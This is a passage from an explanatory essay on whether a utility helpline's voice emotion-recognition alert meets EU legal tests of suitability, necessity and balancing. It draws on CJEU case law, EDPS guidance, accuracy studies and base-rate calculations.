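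The supplier could support staff coaching without inferring employees' emotions. By analogy with the smiling presenter, it could count how often an employee talks over a customer. But if it renamed the irritation score a "raised voice count" and managers still used it to find irritable staff, a regulator could fairly conclude that the purpose was still to infer emotion. Scoring employees from transcripts would avoid the ban, but it would probably be high-risk under a different part of Annex III, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Ranking employees by how many angry callers they had could also be high-risk under that part.

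The supplier's hardest problem is that the distress alert would pick up staff voices if the phone system did not separate the two sides of a call. In a similar case, the European Commission accepts that a bank or supermarket may use cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, but only if the business ensures that the system does not track employees. For the helpline, that condition would require separate channels, with only the caller's side going to the software. The supplier should then test the separation with real calls, because an employee's voice can leak back through a caller's loudspeaker.

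If the supplier cannot separate callers' voices from employees', it should not switch the alert on. Good results for distressed callers would not make the alert lawful, because the ban on reading employees' emotions has no exception for benefits to customers.

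## Testing suitability: does emotion recognition achieve the aim?

Once the supplier can keep employees' voices out of the distress alert, it can test the alert's suitability, meaning whether it gets distressed callers to a trained adviser. Before testing, the supplier has to decide how much proof to require.

### Ink blots and an asylum claim

The closest precedent is *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (2018), in which the Court of Justice decided whether Hungary could use personality tests to check an asylum seeker's sexual orientation. F, a Nigerian man, applied for asylum in April 2015 and said that he feared persecution at home because he was gay. The immigration office found no fundamental contradictions in his account, but it rejected his application because a psychologist could not confirm his orientation. The psychologist had examined his personality and given him three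 tests, in which he had to draw a person in the rain, say what he saw in ink blots (the Rorschach test) and react to a set of portrait photographs (the Szondi test).

F went to a Hungarian court, where a state forensic institute defended the tests as appropriate. The judges thought they were bound by that opinion and asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such a report.

Emotion recognition works much as the psychologist did. It takes a person's outward responses, applies a theory about what they reveal, and reports an inner fact that the person could have stated herself.

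F had agreed to the tests, but the judges gave his agreement little weight. His future depended on the authority, which could have held a refusal against him, so his consent was "not necessarily given freely". The psychologist's report therefore interfered with his private life. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had been more permissive. He would have allowed psychologists' reports if the applicant consented and the methods were sufficiently reliable, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-473/16 / Opinion*. The helpline has a milder version of the consent problem. A customer in arrears who hears that software will analyse her voice can hang up, but then she cannot ask for more time to pay.

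The Court of Justice held that an authority may use such a report only if it rests on "sufficiently reliable methods and principles", judged by the standards of the international scientific community. It left that factual finding to the Hungarian judges but noted that France, the Netherlands and the European Commission had vigorously contested the tests' reliability.

The Court then decided the case on other grounds. Even if the tests were somewhat reliable, they could only roughly indicate F's orientation, which was of little use when his account was already consistent. Trained interviewers could assess what he said. The tests also probed an intimate part of his identity, so the intrusion was too serious for the small benefit. The Court concluded that EU law rules out such reports for this purpose.

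Ferri (2018), in *Assessing Credibility of Asylum Seekers' Statements on Sexual Orientation*, objects that the judges declined to rule on the science and then criticised the tests in detail without citing any appropriate scientific source. The objection is fair, so an assessor can cite *F* as requiring reliable methods, but not as finding that these tests are unreliable.

### Whose scientific standards?

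The judges did not specify which standards they meant. In 2022, Areh, Verkampt and Allan tried to supply some by proposing standards for psychological tests in legal settings and applying them to the Rorschach. The Rorschach did not meet them, and they urged psychologists to stop using it in legal proceedings, even where no court has clearly banned it.

de Ruiter, Giromini and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying Sound and Suspect Use of the Rorschach in Forensic Mental Health*, replied that these standards were unrealistic and neglected two decades of research. They cited a meta-analysis of 65 Rorschach scores, in which 46% had good to excellent support, 15.4% had modest support and 20% had little or none. For the remaining 18.5%, there were no studies of what the score was supposed to measure. One of the reply's authors, Gregory Meyer, helped to develop the scoring system that it recommends,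 so this is not a neutral verdict. Still, both sides agree that the psychologist in F's case misused the test.

That agreement matters more for the helpline than the dispute does. A score can be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another, so a test has to be validated for each conclusion drawn from it. A Rorschach score might be evidence of how a person organises what he sees but not of whom he loves. Similarly, software that recognises anger in actors may have no record of recognising distress in people who ring about a gas bill. De Ruiter and colleagues also accept that evaluators should prefer tests already tried on the relevant population. The supplier should therefore ask the vendor for evidence that the software recognises distress in telephone calls from callers like its own.

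### How much proof a company should need

The supplier might prefer the lenient review that the court applied to legislation in *Fedesa*, where a measure would fail only if it were "manifestly inappropriate". The distress alert would pass this test easily, since it would only have to do somewhat better than chance.

The Court of Justice was also forgiving in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), about an EU law that makes airlines hand over passenger data so that authorities can search it automatically for terrorists and serious criminals. Human review found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated searches in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court accepted that this limited the system's appropriateness but held that it did not make the system inappropriate, because the searches had found some passengers who presented a risk. It added that appropriateness "essentially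 depends" on humans properly checking the matches.

Thönnes and Vavoula criticise this reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). The judges never established how many false matches would be too many. They also did not address the base-rate problem, although it came up at the hearing. When the people a system seeks are very rare, even a good system will flag mostly the wrong people.

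A deployer should have to meet the standard in *F*, because a company has no claim to the deference that legislatures receive. A legislature must also often act on a forecast about a whole society, whereas the supplier can check its claim about individual callers. It holds the recordings, can run a trial before committing itself, and has a financial stake in the answer.

A wrong report could have sent F back to persecution, while a wrong alert may only waste two minutes of a caller's time. The standard in *F* leaves room for this difference because it requires methods to be only *sufficiently* reliable. It seems reasonable to require scientific evidence in every case and let the necessary accuracy depend on what the company does with the result. *Ligue des droits humains* adds the condition that a person must check a weak signal before anyone acts on it.

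### What the software can recognise

The standard reference on faces is a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. According to Inoshita's summary in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026), they found that facial movements do not match emotions one to one, although face-reading systems had assumed they did. More data may not solve this. Inoshita also describes recent work with a co-author in which the uncertainty from ambiguous facial expressions tracked disagreement between human labellers and did not shrink as the data grew.

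Papers on recognising emotion in voices often report accuracy above 90%, but many of them test the software on the same speakers it learned from. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much this inflates the figures. They trained seven model configurations from five published papers on three sets of acted recordings, once with a random split that put the same actors in training and testing, and once with only new speakers in the test. Accuracy was lower with new speakers in all 21 pairings of model and dataset, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The table gives some of their results, including one from a larger fourth dataset. Guessing would score about 13% to 14%.

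| Model | Recordings | Speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Accuracy, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech model (wav2vec2) | EMO-DB | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Pretrained speech model (wav2vec2) | RAVDESS | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Pretrained speech model (wav2vec2) | SAVEE | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% |
| EmoFormer | EARS | 107 | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network | SAVEE | 4 | 88.1% | 25.0% |

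Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that the models had largely memorised how particular actors sound. Some papers made this worse by creating altered copies of each recording before splitting the data, so versions of the same sentence appeared in both the training and test sets.

Only the last column is relevant to a helpline, since nearly every caller is new to the software. The audit is limited because its datasets are mostly tiny and the emotions acted, and at least five of its seven configurations date from 2021 or 2023. The model first trained on a large amount of general speech held up best, and current commercial systems may do even better. A buyer should still ask any vendor whether the speakers in its tests were new to the software.

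Testing a model on a different dataset is harder than testing it on new speakers from the same one. In the experiments for *SETEAB* (2026), a new speech model, researchers trained several models on one of four datasets and tested them on another, and the best averaged 37.5% accuracy. *M4SER* (2025) reached 75.9% in a similar test after training on clips of a television series and classifying acted conversations. However, it had only four emotions to choose from, and its developers had used 30% of the target recordings for tuning. The two figures are therefore not comparable, but they suggest that the supplier would have to adjust the software on its own calls. This requires labelled recordings of real callers, so the trial itself processes personal data and should be included in the assessment.

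The study closest to customer service used text instead of voice. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants held 2,148 written conversations with what they believed was an automated agent, but human operators wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. A model trained on the labelled messages picked the right emotion for 74% of customers' turns, but its macro-F1 score, which gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones, was only 0.43 out of 1. Most messages were neutral, so the model could be right most of the time while doing badly on the emotions a company would care about.

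This problem is worse for the helpline. Only 5% of callers are in distress, so software that never flagged anyone would be right about 95% of calls. The supplier should therefore disregard any single accuracy figure. It needs the sensitivity, which is the share of distressed callers that the software flags, and the specificity, which is the share of other callers that it does not flag.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the software flags 400 of the day's 500 distressed callers, or 80%, and 50 of the 500 speak with an accent that was rare in its training data. It could be flagging only 20 of those 50 (40%) and 380 of the other 450 (84%). Research datasets with four or ten actors are too small to measure such a gap, so the supplier would have to recruit enough volunteers from each group to do so. If it found a gap like this one, the alert would be unsuitable for callers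 with the unfamiliar accent, whatever the overall figure.

### Agreeing with listeners and knowing what a caller feels

All these accuracy figures depend on labels, which usually come from people who listened to a recording and judged how the speaker sounded. A vendor that claims 80% sensitivity probably means that its software flagged 80% of the calls in which listeners heard the emotion, whether or not the callers felt it.

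In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how far the emotion listeners perceive can differ from the emotion speakers report. They trained models on listeners' labels for 237 hours of podcast speech, then used them on unacted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation (calm to excited) against listeners' ratings, but only 0.03 against speakers' own. For valence (negative to positive), most models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against speakers' own ratings.

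Human listeners also judged those monologues poorly. Their labels did not agree at all with the speakers' own ratings of activation, and agreement on valence was only 0.30. Software that copies listeners will tend to repeat their mistakes. Labat and colleagues found a similar gap in their customer-service chats, where agreement between participants' own labels and observers' labels was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two sets of labels matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger.

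One result in El-Tawil and colleagues favours the helpline. Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them personally, as a caller who may lose her heating presumably is. But a language model estimated how much each topic mattered, with only a rough human check. The models that worked from the speakers' words also consistently beat the audio model on valence, so much of the useful signal may lie in what a caller says rather than how she sounds.

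The speakers' own ratings can also be wrong. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared authors' labels for their own posts with other people's labels, and they concede that nobody can verify from outside whether an author's label is true. In *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues tried to detect depression from the voices of 267 people in telephone interviews. They could check their results against diagnoses from a structured clinical interview, but no such interview exists for distress about a bill.

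Inoshita argues from the disagreement between labellers that the person who has an emotion should have the final say about what it means. Some of that disagreement would remain however many people labelled a recording, and a high confidence score does not show that the software has resolved it. The statistics alone do not establish Inoshita's conclusion. It also needs the premise, which Inoshita states openly, that nobody should treat a system as an authority on something it cannot recover. The premise is reasonable, and it supports the rule that a caller's answer always overrides the software's score.

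The supplier wants people who need help to reach an adviser, which does not require knowing what they feel. It can check this more directly by recording whether callers accept the transfer and whether advisers find that the callers need a payment plan. These outcomes are a better standard than listeners' labels, at least for callers who reach an adviser. For the rest, the supplier would have to follow up a random sample of callers whom the software did not flag.

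### What 80% sensitivity means for 10,000 callers

Suppose the supplier's trial goes well and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. On an ordinary day, it would sort the helpline's callers as follows.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,825 flags are right, or about 22%. The general formula makes it easier to see why:

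Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of callers in distress, here 5%. The top of the fraction is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The bottom adds 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425 for false alarms, so the result is 0.04 ÷ 0.1825, or about 0.22. Most alarms are false because callers who are not in distress outnumber those who are by 19 to 1.

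Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the software caught all 500 distressed callers, only 26% of its flags would be right. Specificity matters much more, but it would have to reach almost 96% for half the flags to be right. The results also depend on the base rate. On a separate line for customers in arrears, where perhaps 30% of callers are in distress, about 70% of the same software's flags would be right. A vendor's figures from one client's phone line therefore do not carry over to another's.

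The assumed accuracy may also be too high. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 50 studies that tried to detect depression from what people said or wrote. The average sensitivity was 76%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 71%, compared with 82.5% for the hypothetical helpline software. The two pooled figures imply a specificity of roughly 66%, although they come from different subsets of the studies. Detecting distress is a different task from detecting depression, but if the helpline software did no better, it would flag 380 distressed callers and 3,230 others, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

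### Routing a call

Of the callers the software flags, 22% are in distress, more than four times the rate among all callers. Among unflagged callers, the rate is only about 1%. The software therefore makes a real if modest contribution to the aim, because it helps the supplier find the callers it wants to reach.

Whether the system still contributes to the aim in practice depends on what happens after a call is flagged. If every flag triggered an automatic transfer, trained advisers would spend most of their day on people who only wanted to submit a meter reading, and distressed callers might wait longer than before. If the employee on the line instead asked, "Would it help to talk to someone about payments?", a false alarm would take about half a minute. For 1,825 flags, that comes to about 15 hours of staff time a day, which is manageable for a helpline of this size.

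The check has to be genuine. Thönnes and Vavoula warn that people over-rely on automated recommendations and more readily accept those that fit their prejudices. Helpline staff might instead start ignoring an alert that is wrong four times out of five. They might also stop listening for distress in callers the software has not flagged, so the alert could leave some people worse off.

The supplier also cannot claim credit for all 400 callers. If staff already notice 300 of the 500 without any software, the software would find 80% of the remaining 200, or 160. The true number is probably lower, because the software may also miss callers who hide their distress well enough that experienced staff don't notice it. The best test would be to switch the alert on for a random half of calls and compare how many callers in each half reach an adviser and turn out to need one. If the difference is close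 to zero, the alert fails at this stage, whatever sensitivity the vendor advertises.

On the assumed figures, the alert is suitable for prompting an offer of help if staff check each flag with the caller and the trial shows that more people reach an adviser as a result.

### Refusing a service

The same score is unsuitable for deciding what help a customer gets. If the supplier gave extra time to pay only to callers the software flagged, every day it would refuse 100 people in distress and an unknown number of calm callers who have no money. It would also give extra time to some of the 1,425 who did not need it.

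The supplier could also use the score against the people it flags, for example by refusing to let them change tariff by phone on the theory that upset customers make poor decisions. If all the flagged callers asked to switch, 1,425 of the 1,825 refusals would go to people wrongly flagged as distressed. For nine out of ten refusals to go to people who were distressed, the software would need a specificity of about 99.5%. Even then, it would only have detected distress, which does not show that anyone is unable to choose a tariff.

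The reasoning in *F* applies to both uses. The judges held that an authority could not base its decision solely on an expert's report, and that an approximate result was of little value when the person concerned had given a consistent account. A human check makes the routing suitable but not the refusal, because an employee who asks the caller about her income and arrears already has a proper basis for deciding whether to give her more time, and the score adds nothing to it.

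## Testing necessity: would something less intrusive do as well?

Even if the distress alert passes the suitability stage, the supplier has to ask whether a less intrusive method would get distressed callers to an adviser just as well. If one would, the software fails the necessity test, however accurate it is.

### Listing the alternatives

In its 2017 necessity toolkit, the EDPS tells lawmakers to explain first why existing measures are not enough, then why less intrusive new ones would not be enough either, and to support both claims with verifiable facts. An alternative has to be real and "comparably effective", but it may combine several measures. As a rule of thumb, the EDPS considers a measure less intrusive if it covers part of the population rather than everybody, or lasts for a short time rather than a long one. Using one category of data is also usually less intrusive than using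 several.

The supplier's list might look like this:

- change nothing, and rely on staff to notice callers who sound upset
- train staff to listen better
- have staff ask every caller whether paying the bill is a problem
- add a keypad question to the recorded menu, "Do you need extra help today?"
- contact customers whose billing records show missed payments
- run the voice software only on a line for customers in arrears

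The last entry is the same software with a smaller reach. Assessors can easily miss options like this if they look only for a rival product.

The EDPS has applied the same method to organisations that wanted to install technology, whose position is closer to the supplier's. In 2010 it advised EU institutions on video surveillance and treated an alternative as adequate unless it was infeasible or "significantly less effective" than cameras. In 2014 it told an EU body not to use fingerprints to record working hours, because staff could sign in, fill in attendance sheets or use magnetic badges. Unlike fingerprints, badges can be lent to colleagues, so the EDPS evidently did not require the alternatives to be equally effective.

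### How the Court of Justice applies the test

EU rules once required member states to publish, on a searchable website, the name of everyone who received certain farm subsidies, with their municipality and the amount. A farming partnership and a full-time farmer in the German state of Hesse objected that the aid made up 30% to 70% of recipients' income, so anyone could work out roughly what they earned.

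In *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted that publishing the names of farm aid recipients served transparency about public money. But it found nothing to show that the EU institutions had considered a less intrusive version, such as limiting publication according to how long or how often people had received aid, or how much they got. Governments replied that a threshold would mislead taxpayers into thinking only large farms got aid. The Court answered that officials could publish some names and add information about the remaining recipients. It declared the rules invalid as far as they applied to individuals.

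The institutions lost partly because they had not looked for alternatives. A company that never considered a keypad could lose for the same reason. The judges thought it enough that partial publication might still give taxpayers a sufficiently accurate picture. They did not find that it would inform taxpayers just as well, and it presumably would not, since taxpayers would see fewer names.

The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which concerned a law requiring companies to store communications data for between six months and two years. The court found storage appropriate because it gave investigators additional chances to solve serious crimes, even though some people could avoid it by communicating anonymously. On necessity, it criticised the law for covering practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to serious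 crime. The law did not limit storage to a particular period, area or group of people, set no objective limit on who could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The court held that the importance of fighting crime could not by itself make such a measure necessary.

Again, the judges did not identify an alternative that would catch as many criminals. Storing data from only one region or group would probably catch fewer than storing everyone's.

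The helpline raises the same questions of scope, because 95% of the callers it analyses are not in distress. Storage is easier to settle, because staff need the alert only while the caller is on the line. There is no need to keep it with the call recording, as the vendor's package does.

### What "strictly necessary" adds

The judges used the phrase "strictly necessary" in both cases, and this changes the test in practice. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the seriousness of the intrusion and the importance of data protection reduced the legislature's discretion, which had been wide in *Fedesa*. Each part of a measure must also be strictly necessary, even if the measure's purpose is justified. The EDPS tests the people covered, the data collected and the storage period separately.

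The phrase "strictly necessary" may also change who has to prove what. Under the lenient test of cases like *Fedesa*, the challenger bears the heavy burden of proving that an equally effective alternative exists. Lind and Strand (2011), in *A New Proportionality Test for Fundamental Rights?*, observe that this burden seems to have shifted in *Schecke*. The judges had taken the phrase from *Satamedia* (2008), a dispute over a Finnish publication that disclosed the incomes of some 1.2 million taxpayers, where they had to reconcile privacy with freedom of expression. Lind and Strand find it surprising that the judges used it to review EU legislation, and they think the judgment gave transparency too little weight.

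That criticism may hold for legislation, but the lenient rule is a poor fit for a company. The supplier chose the software and holds the call data, and callers cannot test whether a keypad would work as well.

The judges did not go on to a separate balancing stage in either case. The EDPS's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) explain that necessity is a precondition, so an unnecessary measure is unlawful whatever its benefits and no balancing is needed. Another explanation is that the judges had already done some of the weighing. In *Schecke*, they criticised the institutions for failing to balance transparency against privacy in a passage supposedly about necessity. The EDPS noticed the same overlap in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a later ruling on stored communications data.

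### The equal-effectiveness problem

Under the usual rule, a measure fails the necessity test only if a less intrusive alternative would be equally effective. Few alternatives would be, because people have little reason to propose an intrusive measure unless it achieves at least slightly more than a milder one.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends the rule in its strict form. In *Necessity* (2012), he argues that the legislator must choose, from all the means that may advance its purpose, the one that least limits the right. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, explains that this comparison is demanding because the alternative must serve the purpose with the same intensity and efficiency, and differ only in being less intrusive. Judges therefore set aside an alternative that costs more or achieves a little less until the balancing stage.

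The Israeli Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Beit Sourik*, a case about the route of the barrier separating Israelis from Palestinians. The challengers proposed routes that would do less harm to Palestinians, but the judges accepted the army's view that these offered less security. The army's route therefore passed the necessity test, though it failed at the balancing stage.

Bilchitz objects that under the strict reading almost no measure would fail the necessity stage, and that judges do not consistently follow that reading. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, held that a ban on selling confectionery that looked like chocolate but was mostly puffed rice with cocoa powder was unnecessary, because labels would protect consumers "equally effectively". Labels would in fact protect them less well, since some shoppers don't read them. Robert Alexy, who derives the necessity test from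 the idea that rights should be realised as far as possible, approved of the ruling but wrote that labels served consumers "broadly" equally well.

In 2009 Beverley McLachlin, then Canada's chief justice, proposed a looser test, which is whether the alternative achieves the objective "in a real and substantial manner". Bilchitz adopts this test and accepts that it brings some balancing into the necessity stage, because someone has to decide whether a smaller intrusion makes up for achieving less. He still sees balancing as a separate final stage, used to decide whether even the best of the measures compared under necessity justifies its intrusion on the right. Dieter Grimm, a former German constitutional judge, gives the example of a law that lets police shoot someone dead when nothing else will protect a piece of property. This law passes every earlier stage, so it can be rejected only at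 the balancing stage.

Grimm opposes the Canadian approach. He warns that judges deceive themselves when they make value judgements under a neutral-sounding heading, and that mixing the stages makes results less predictable. This objection is serious for company assessments, because they don't come with a judge's published reasons in which readers could spot the mixing. But nearly every product passes the test on a strict reading, so an assessor can report a pass without having learned anything about the product.

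The necessity test can also be too strict. If a measure fails whenever a slightly milder option would work equally well, a judge with some imagination can always find such an option, as US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun complained in 1979. Bilchitz therefore counts only feasible alternatives, but would not let governments decide for themselves what is feasible. In *S v Williams* (1995), South Africa's government defended whipping young offenders by saying it lacked the resources for other punishments. The Constitutional Court examined the claim, pointed to options such as community service, and held that the state should make resources available. A supplier that says it has too few staff to ask callers about their bills should expect similar questions.

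In *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025) ask whether the test requires less intrusive means or the least intrusive means. They find that the Court of Justice's data protection rulings clarify this somewhat but leave questions open.

### The keypad and the voice software

Suppose the supplier tries the keypad question for a month. On an average day, 300 of the 500 distressed callers press the key, and so do 190 other callers. These results compare with those of the voice software, at its assumed accuracy, as follows.

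| | Keypad question | Voice software |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed callers flagged, out of 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Other callers flagged, out of 9,500 | 190 | 1,425 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 22% |
| Voices analysed | 0 | 10,000 |

The software finds 100 more distressed callers, which is one for every 100 voices it analyses. It also raises 1,235 more false alarms.

The software passes the necessity test on Barak's strict reading, because the keypad found 300 and the software found 400. It would pass even if the keypad had found 399. The keypad's better precision makes no difference, since precision is not the aim.

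The EDPS's wording is harder to apply, because an assessor would have to decide whether a keypad that finds a quarter fewer people than the software is "comparably effective" or "significantly less effective". With 100 people a day at stake, the second description seems more natural, so the software probably passes this version of the test too.

On Bilchitz's reading, voice analysis probably fails the necessity test. A keypad that reaches 60% of distressed callers achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner without analysing anyone's voice. The assessor must still decide whether sparing 10,000 callers that analysis makes up for missing 100 who are distressed. This is a judgement, and another assessor, thinking of a family about to lose its heating, could reasonably disagree.

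The comparison changes once the supplier measures how many people reach an adviser, which is its aim. Callers who press a key have already asked for help, whereas callers flagged by the software may decline it. If every distressed caller who pressed the key accepted a transfer, but a quarter of those flagged by the software refused, each method would bring 300 people to an adviser, and the software would fail the necessity test even on the strict reading.

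The supplier also has to compare combinations of methods. Suppose staff notice 300 of the 500 distressed callers by ear, and the keypad and the software each work as well on the 200 they miss as on distressed callers overall. Staff and keypad together would then find 420 people, more than the 400 the software finds alone. Staff and software together would find 460, so the software's advantage over the keypad shrinks from 100 callers to 40. The assumption may be wrong, because callers who hide their distress from staff may also be too proud to press a key.

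Only a trial can settle this. The supplier should introduce the keypad first and measure how many callers it misses before analysing anyone's voice. It should then test the software alongside the keypad to learn how many callers only the software can reach.

### Errors that make the test too easy

The proper baseline for the software is what staff and the keypad already achieve, but a vendor is likely to compare it with doing nothing. The evidence must also concern the problem the measure addresses. In 2011 the EDPS criticised the case for an EU law on airline passenger data because it used a figure for all crimes, 14,000 offences per 100,000 people, to support a measure against terrorism and serious transnational crime. National statistics on energy debt would be equally weak evidence that the supplier's staff overlook distressed callers.

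Another error is to define the aim too narrowly, for example as "detecting emotion", which no keypad could achieve. Barak, quoted by Bilchitz, argues that the more specifically a court describes a purpose, the harder it is to find a milder way of achieving it. The EDPS reasoned similarly when the Commission redrafted the farm subsidy rules after *Schecke*. Officials might have to name recipients if the aim was to let the public check what they did with the money, but the need for names was much less obvious if the aim was only to check how the EU spent its budget.

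Companies may also mistake cost savings for necessity. If the supplier's staff spent ten seconds asking each caller about bills, the question would take about 28 hours of staff time a day. But the EDPS does not accept convenience, cost-effectiveness or the availability of a cheap technology as proof of necessity. It leaves the cost of alternatives to the balancing stage.

Administrative burden can sometimes matter, however. In *Schecke* the judges upheld the publication of companies' names, partly because checking whether each one identified a person would have put an unreasonable burden on the authorities. Twenty-eight hours is not obviously unreasonable for this helpline, whose staff already spend 1,000 hours a day on the phone if an average call lasts six minutes.

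### Does a safety system need to recognise emotion?

An employer who relies on the medical or safety exception to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work also has to compare the system with less intrusive alternatives, because the exception covers only what is strictly necessary.

A haulage company that wants to stop its drivers from falling asleep could install a camera that watches for closing eyelids. The camera infers fatigue, which the European Commission treats as a physical state, so the company does not need the exception. If the vendor's package also infers anger, that feature has to pass the test separately. The company might argue that angry drivers cause more crashes. Even if they do, the lorry can record speeding and hard braking, which are more directly related to crashes than a guess about the driver's mood. The company would have to justify those records too, because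 they are personal data, but it would not be inferring anyone's feelings.

A petrol station worker alone at night is a harder case, because she may be unable to reach a panic button if threatened. Software that recognised fear in her voice could call for help. But a detector that responds to screams or raised voices might work equally well, and the Commission does not count detecting a raised voice as emotion recognition.

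Safety aims usually depend on something that emotion only hints at, such as dangerous driving or an attack, and an employer can often detect that directly. Some medical aims are different because the emotional state itself needs treatment. An employee with an anxiety disorder may need software that reads her emotions to warn her of an approaching panic attack. But a version that reports only to her would serve the medical aim equally well, so one that also reports to her manager fails the necessity test even on Barak's strict reading.

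## Balancing the benefit against the intrusion

A tool can work well and have no good substitute, yet still intrude on people's privacy more than its benefit justifies. If the distress alert passes the necessity test because it would detect some distressed callers whom both the staff and the keypad question miss, the supplier still has to decide whether detecting them justifies analysing 10,000 voices a day.

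### The EDPS's four steps

The EDPS wrote its 2019 guidelines on balancing for lawmakers, but a company can follow the same steps:

1. Assess how important the aim is and how far the measure would achieve it.
2. Assess how many people the measure affects, how much it collects and how deeply it intrudes.
3. Weigh the benefit against the intrusion.
4. If the intrusion is too great, drop the measure or add safeguards, then repeat both the necessity test and the balancing.

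The EDPS counts as a benefit only what a new measure adds to existing ones. If the keypad works as assumed earlier, it and the staff together find 420 of the 500 distressed callers, and the software would flag 64 of the remaining 80. The benefit is therefore at most 64 callers a day, or one for every 156 voices analysed.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wanted a measure to fail the test if nobody had assessed existing measures. In its softer final wording, the EDPS says only that the test has not been "duly performed" in that case.

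The EDPS also warns that weighing is difficult, if not impossible, when only the benefits or only the costs are known. Its example is the draft agreement on sending airline passenger data to Canada that the Court of Justice rejected in 2017. The draft did not clearly define which data Canada would receive or how automated screening would work, so nobody could tell how intrusive it was. The supplier would also be unable to judge the intrusion if the vendor refused to list everything its package infers.

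The best guide to this weighing is a pair of rulings on police access to telephone data, in which the Court of Justice compared the seriousness of the intrusion with the importance of its purpose. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), police investigating a stolen wallet and phone wanted the names of people who had activated SIM cards in that phone over 12 days. The Court held that names alone did not allow precise conclusions about anyone's private life, so the intrusion was not serious and the fight against ordinary crime could justify it. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the law required companies to store everybody's communications data, a serious intrusion that only the fight against serious crime could justify.

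### What makes reading emotion more intrusive

The EDPS lists questions for grading an intrusion. The table applies the main ones to the helpline.

| Factor | More intrusive | Less intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Covertness | Callers hear only a general notice, or none | Staff tell a caller when the software has flagged her |
| Scale | Every caller, and anyone audible nearby | Callers on a line for customers in arrears |
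| Vulnerability | Callers who are ill, in debt or very young | Callers with little at stake |
| Storage | Scores stay in the customer's account | Scores disappear when the call ends |
| Consequences | A higher price or a refusal | An offer of help that the caller can decline |
| Ability to refuse | Only by hanging up | Analysis only for callers who agree, with equal service for the rest |

Storage probably matters most to judges, because stored data can build up into a profile. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Advocate General distinguished data kept for months, which belongs to a person's present life, from data kept for years, which reaches into what people experience as memory. He found no sufficient reason to keep communications data for a year or more.

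The judges in that case thought that storing and using people's data without telling them would make them feel constantly watched. A notice removes the secrecy but creates another problem. A caller who knows that software is checking her voice for signs of distress may flatten her voice or put off calling, and she may be the person the alert is meant to find.

Vulnerability counts on both sides. The alert is valuable because it looks for people in trouble, and intrusive for the same reason.

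The EDPS accepts that an effect can be minor for each person and still significant for society. It applied similar reasoning to a plan to screen all visa-free travellers to the EU automatically, when only a limited number might pose a risk. The helpline raises the same issue because 95% of callers are analysed for the sake of the other 5%. An assessor who adds up 10,000 small intrusions should also add up the small benefits, because adding up only one side would decide the result in advance.

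The consequences determine how much the software's errors matter. When the Court examined the Canadian agreement, it was troubled by a "significant" margin of error and insisted that final decisions rest on an individual assessment by a human. The helpline software's 1,425 false alarms a day each take half a minute of a caller's time if an employee only asks a question. They would harm callers far more if the supplier used the score to set prices.

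The EDPS does not say how much weight to give each factor, so the assessor has to combine them into one grade and give reasons for it.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy tried to make this comparison explicit. He starts from what he calls the Law of Balancing, under which the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he finds this rule in decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court.

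One case concerned *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional judges found that the award seriously interfered with free expression. In their view, "born Murderer" was one of a series of jokes about public figures and harmed him moderately at most, so it could not justify the award. Calling him a "cripple" humiliated and seriously harmed him, so damages for that insult could stand.

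Alexy turns this kind of reasoning into a formula. With the right on one side and the aim on the other, it runs:

Weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

- **I₁** is the intensity of the intrusion on the right, and **I₂** is how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. Each is 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious).
- **W₁** and **W₂** are abstract weights, meaning how important the right and the aim are apart from the case. Alexy thinks that life outweighs a general freedom to do as one likes, but that many constitutional principles weigh the same, in which case the two values cancel out.
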